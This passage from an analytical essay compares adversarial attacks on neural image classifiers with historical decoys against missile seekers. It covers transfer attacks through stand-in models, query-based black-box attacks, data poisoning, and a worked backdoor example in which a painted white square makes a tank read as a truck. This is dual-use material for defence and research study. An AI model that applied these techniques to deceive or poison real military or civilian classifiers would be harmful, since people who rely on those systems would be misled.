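Experiments with real networks broadly support the effect of input size, though with exceptions. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, the vulnerability of common network designs grows as the square root of the number of inputs. Its experiments suggest that a form of adversarial training can remove this dependence. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that robustness generally falls as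 pictures get larger, but that it was also poor against most attacks when pictures were very small, perhaps because the networks had overfitted.

In the largest of these tests, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to four sizes and trained 192 networks, some with defences. The Italian defence company Leonardo funded part of the work. Smaller changes to each pixel value were enough to deceive the networks when the pictures were larger, even for networks that had gone through adversarial training. For one such network, which sorted photographs of vegetable seeds, the typical change needed to deceive it on 90% of pictures fell from about 4.0 at 64 pixels square to about 1.7 at 400 pixels square, on the scale from 0 to 255.

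The weighted-sum model predicts a steeper fall in the required change, from 4.0 to about 0.6, because a picture 400 pixels square has 6.25 times as many pixels along each side as one 64 pixels square. Size therefore matters in this network, but less than the model implies. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether known theorems about high-dimensional spaces could explain their results. Those theorems assume that each class of picture is spread fairly evenly through the space of possible pictures, but real classes occupied tiny, shrinking parts of it. The researchers leave the cause open.

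An opponent outdoors cannot touch every pixel. In the weighted-sum example, somebody who controls only 4% of the picture, or 400 inputs, has to shift each of them by 0.5 to get the same effect:

400 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2.0

A change of half the full scale is easy to see, which is why printed patches look like posters while altered image files look normal. A seeker's opponent can make even larger changes. In the earlier two-colour example, the flare raised the short-band signal from 1 to 21. Having few inputs doesn't protect a missile from an opponent who can change them that much. A trained classifier's extra inputs let an opponent deceive it without people noticing, but the opponent can exploit this fully only with access to the image file.

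### Systems between a rule and a network

Zhang and colleagues suggested combining neural networks with hand-designed image features, hoping that an attack on one would not affect the other. They added that, according to a 2019 study, hand-designed features are also vulnerable to changes to an image file. This is unsurprising, since the features are calculated from thousands of pixels.

An imaging seeker that measures the shapes of warm regions could fail in a similar way. Suppose an aircraft covers 20 by 5 pixels, a length-to-width ratio of 4, and a cloud of decoys burns just beside it. If a thin warm trail, perhaps only a handful of pixels, connects the two, the software may treat them as one region of 20 by 20 pixels with a ratio of 1, and reject it.

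Most systems therefore fall somewhere between a pure rule and a pure network, as the table shows.

| System | What it receives | Who chose the features | Who set the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-colour seeker | Two signals | Engineers | Engineers |
| Imaging seeker with shape rules | Thousands of pixels, reduced to a few properties | Engineers | Engineers |
| Classifier trained on hand-made features | Thousands of pixels, reduced to a list of properties | Engineers | Training |
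| Logistic regression on pixels | Every pixel | Nobody, as each pixel has its own weight | Training |
| Neural network | Every pixel | Training | Training |

Reducing the image to a few properties limits what an opponent can adjust, but it also discards information that might have exposed a decoy.

### Automatic search and stand-in models

The testers who flew Atoll seekers behind a bomber had to burn real flares to learn what worked. An attacker with a copy of a neural network can test a change for the cost of a calculation. The method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced needs one gradient for each picture. Every pixel moves by the same amount ε:

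change = ε · sign(gradient)

Anyone with a simulator can also search for a seeker's weaknesses automatically, by varying a simulated flare until it works, but the simulator only approximates the missile. A stolen network is an exact copy, so any input that deceives it on the attacker's computer will also deceive the original, as long as both receive the input in the same form.

The small-image experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much an attacker gains from having an exact copy of the system. They tested attackers with full knowledge of the system and with none, as well as three who each knew part of it. Without an attack, the network's accuracy was 73%.

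| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The network itself, with all its weights | 8% |
| The training pictures and the network's design | 10% |
| The design, but different training pictures | 15% |
| The training pictures, but a stand-in half the size | 16% |
| Neither the pictures nor the design | 18% |

The attacker without the pictures, design or weights did 55 points of damage, about 85% of what the attacker with all three did. Adding the weights to the pictures and design increased the damage by only 2 points. Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to protect its training data and model details, but by their figures, complete secrecy would have reduced the damage to this network by 10 points.

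An attacker can also build a stand-in by sending pictures to the target classifier and recording the labels it returns. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), images made with stand-ins trained on 800 queries misled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. The stand-in need not be the same kind of model as the target classifier. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression both worked as stand-ins for every kind of classifier tested except decision trees.

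These results probably overstate how well the attacks would work. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that studies of supposedly uninformed attackers often give them the target model's training data, or at least the number of classes the model distinguishes, and that this inflates the success rates. RAND's uninformed attacker gathered separate pictures but apparently still knew that there were ten classes. An army facing an unfamiliar drone may not know whether its classifier distinguishes ten types of vehicle or only separates vehicles from background.

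The 800 queries are even harder to obtain in war. An image service returns a result for every picture, but a target can observe a missile's response only once and may be destroyed in the process. Someone could set out painted vehicles and watch which ones the drones attack, but each observation would mean losing a vehicle, and human operators and bad weather would make the results harder to interpret.

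A low transfer rate is weak evidence that a detector is safe. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 60 programs that detect faked images, using each as a stand-in for building attacks on each of the others, which makes 3,540 pairs. Success depended heavily on the pairing. Attacks transferred better between detectors that shared a basic design or training data, and which of these mattered more depended on the attack. A detector could therefore look safe when attacked through one stand-in, or on average over many, and still fail against another, even if its design and training data were concealed.

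Attacks also transferred between seekers. A flare that outshone an engine drew away nearly every early heat-seeking missile, because they all followed the brighter source. Flare makers could predict this kind of transfer from physics without seeing the missile. For example, any seeker that compares temperatures should accept a decoy with an engine's spectrum. Attackers have no comparable theory for predicting which two networks will share a weakness, so they have to build several stand-ins and hope that one is close enough.

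### Changing a rule and retraining a network

Retraining a classifier requires examples of a deception but not an understanding of how it works. It almost fully restored the performance of RAND's radar detector after the simulated reflector attack, without anyone working out how a reflector changes a tank's echo. German engineers facing chaff had to find a physical difference between foil and bombers before they could build a filter.

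A new rule can be easier to check than a retrained classifier. Suppose a seeker accepts an object only if its ratio of long-wave to short-wave energy is above 2, and engineers add a second requirement, that the object must not have brightened suddenly. The revised seeker cannot accept anything that the old one rejected, because the new requirement only removes objects. The engineers know this without testing, so they can use their trials to check whether the seeker now rejects real aircraft.

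Retraining gives no such assurance, because it adjusts weights that affect every picture. A network that has learned to see tanks under reflectors may begin to accept an old decoy or miss a truck that it used to recognise. Some changes to a rule are also less safe than an added requirement. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.5 would let in new decoys, but the engineer could identify them as the objects with ratios between 1.5 and 2.

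The number of possible inputs also limits how thorough testing can be. If a seeker measures two signals at 100 levels each, there are 10,000 possible combinations, and a computer can check them all. A picture with 10,000 pixels, each either black or white, has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible versions. Testers can try only a tiny sample, and an opponent may search outside it. Defences with a mathematical guarantee restore some certainty, but only for changes up to a stated size to pictures the testers have checked, and they greatly reduce accuracy.

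Reading the weights does not solve the problem yet. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on fragile features, no explanation of its answers can be both understandable to people and faithful to what the network does. An explanation based only on wheels and a turret would leave out patterns that decided the answer. Adversarial training seems to help. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it made a network's weights easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis used a second network to break down the internal signals of a trained image classifier into simpler components, and found that this method worked better on robust versions of the classifier. These two results would not be enough for an engineer to certify a weapon.

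Being able to read a rule also has limited value. The AIM-9P's manufacturer could read its rule in full, but the rule still failed because the missing information was about Soviet flares, not the missile. Later seekers combined several rules that could trigger one another, and testers sometimes could not tell which had acted. A small network with a few inputs might be easier to check than a missile with a dozen interacting rules.

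### Corrupting the training data

Because training sets the boundary, an opponent can attack a classifier before it is in service by corrupting the training examples, which engineers call data poisoning. A crude version is possible in the earlier threshold model, where targets average 2 and decoys average 0. Suppose training puts the threshold halfway between the two averages, at 1. If an opponent gets 100 false examples that measure 5 into a file of 900 real decoys, the file's average rises to 0.5 and the threshold moves to 1.25. The system then misses 22.7% of targets instead of 15.9%.

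A careful owner could notice this by testing on clean data. A backdoor, which Kwik thinks is the hidden flaw most likely to count as an attack, is harder to find. Suppose an opponent adds a few dozen pictures of tanks with a white square on the turret, all labelled "truck", to a training set of many thousands. The square perfectly predicts "truck" in those pictures, so the network may learn the association as it would any other useful pattern. Clean test pictures contain no white squares, so the network's score on them hardly changes. If someone paints a white square on a real tank years later, the network may classify it as a truck.

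Li and colleagues compare fragile features to backdoors that occur naturally in photographs. Even a meaningless pattern can produce whatever classification its author wants, so a pattern's usefulness for classifying pictures doesn't show that it is related to the object. An opponent who cannot plant a pattern might therefore look for one that the data already contains.

Poisoning with false labels requires access to the training images or to the people who label them. An army that photographs and labels vehicles itself can guard against that. But pictures of an enemy's equipment have to come partly from places the enemy controls. The Hornet drone, for example, reportedly learned from thousands of hours of video of Russian vehicles. An opponent could exploit this without access to the data by painting the same conspicuous marking on every tank in peacetime and removing it when war begins.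 The labels would all be correct, but a network that had come to rely on the marking would miss tanks without it.

The accounts of Window, the Atoll trials and the 1987 Sidewinder test describe secrecy and captured hardware, but none mentions an attempt to plant false measurements in the other side's design data. This would have been possible in principle, because designers set their rules from recorded signatures. An air force could have flown in peacetime with a misleading heat signature or let the enemy capture unrepresentative flares.

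A seeker designer was better protected against planted data than a classifier's owner is, because a rejection rule depends on a few numbers that physics constrains. An engineer would suspect a recording that showed a jet engine with the spectrum of burning magnesium. Nobody can specify what thousands of pixel patterns in a picture of a tank should be, so a planted pattern has no obvious expected value to conflict with. The owner can still compare sources. If a marking appears on every tank in footage that the opponent released but on few tanks in satellite pictures from the same months, the owner should find out why before training the network on that footage.
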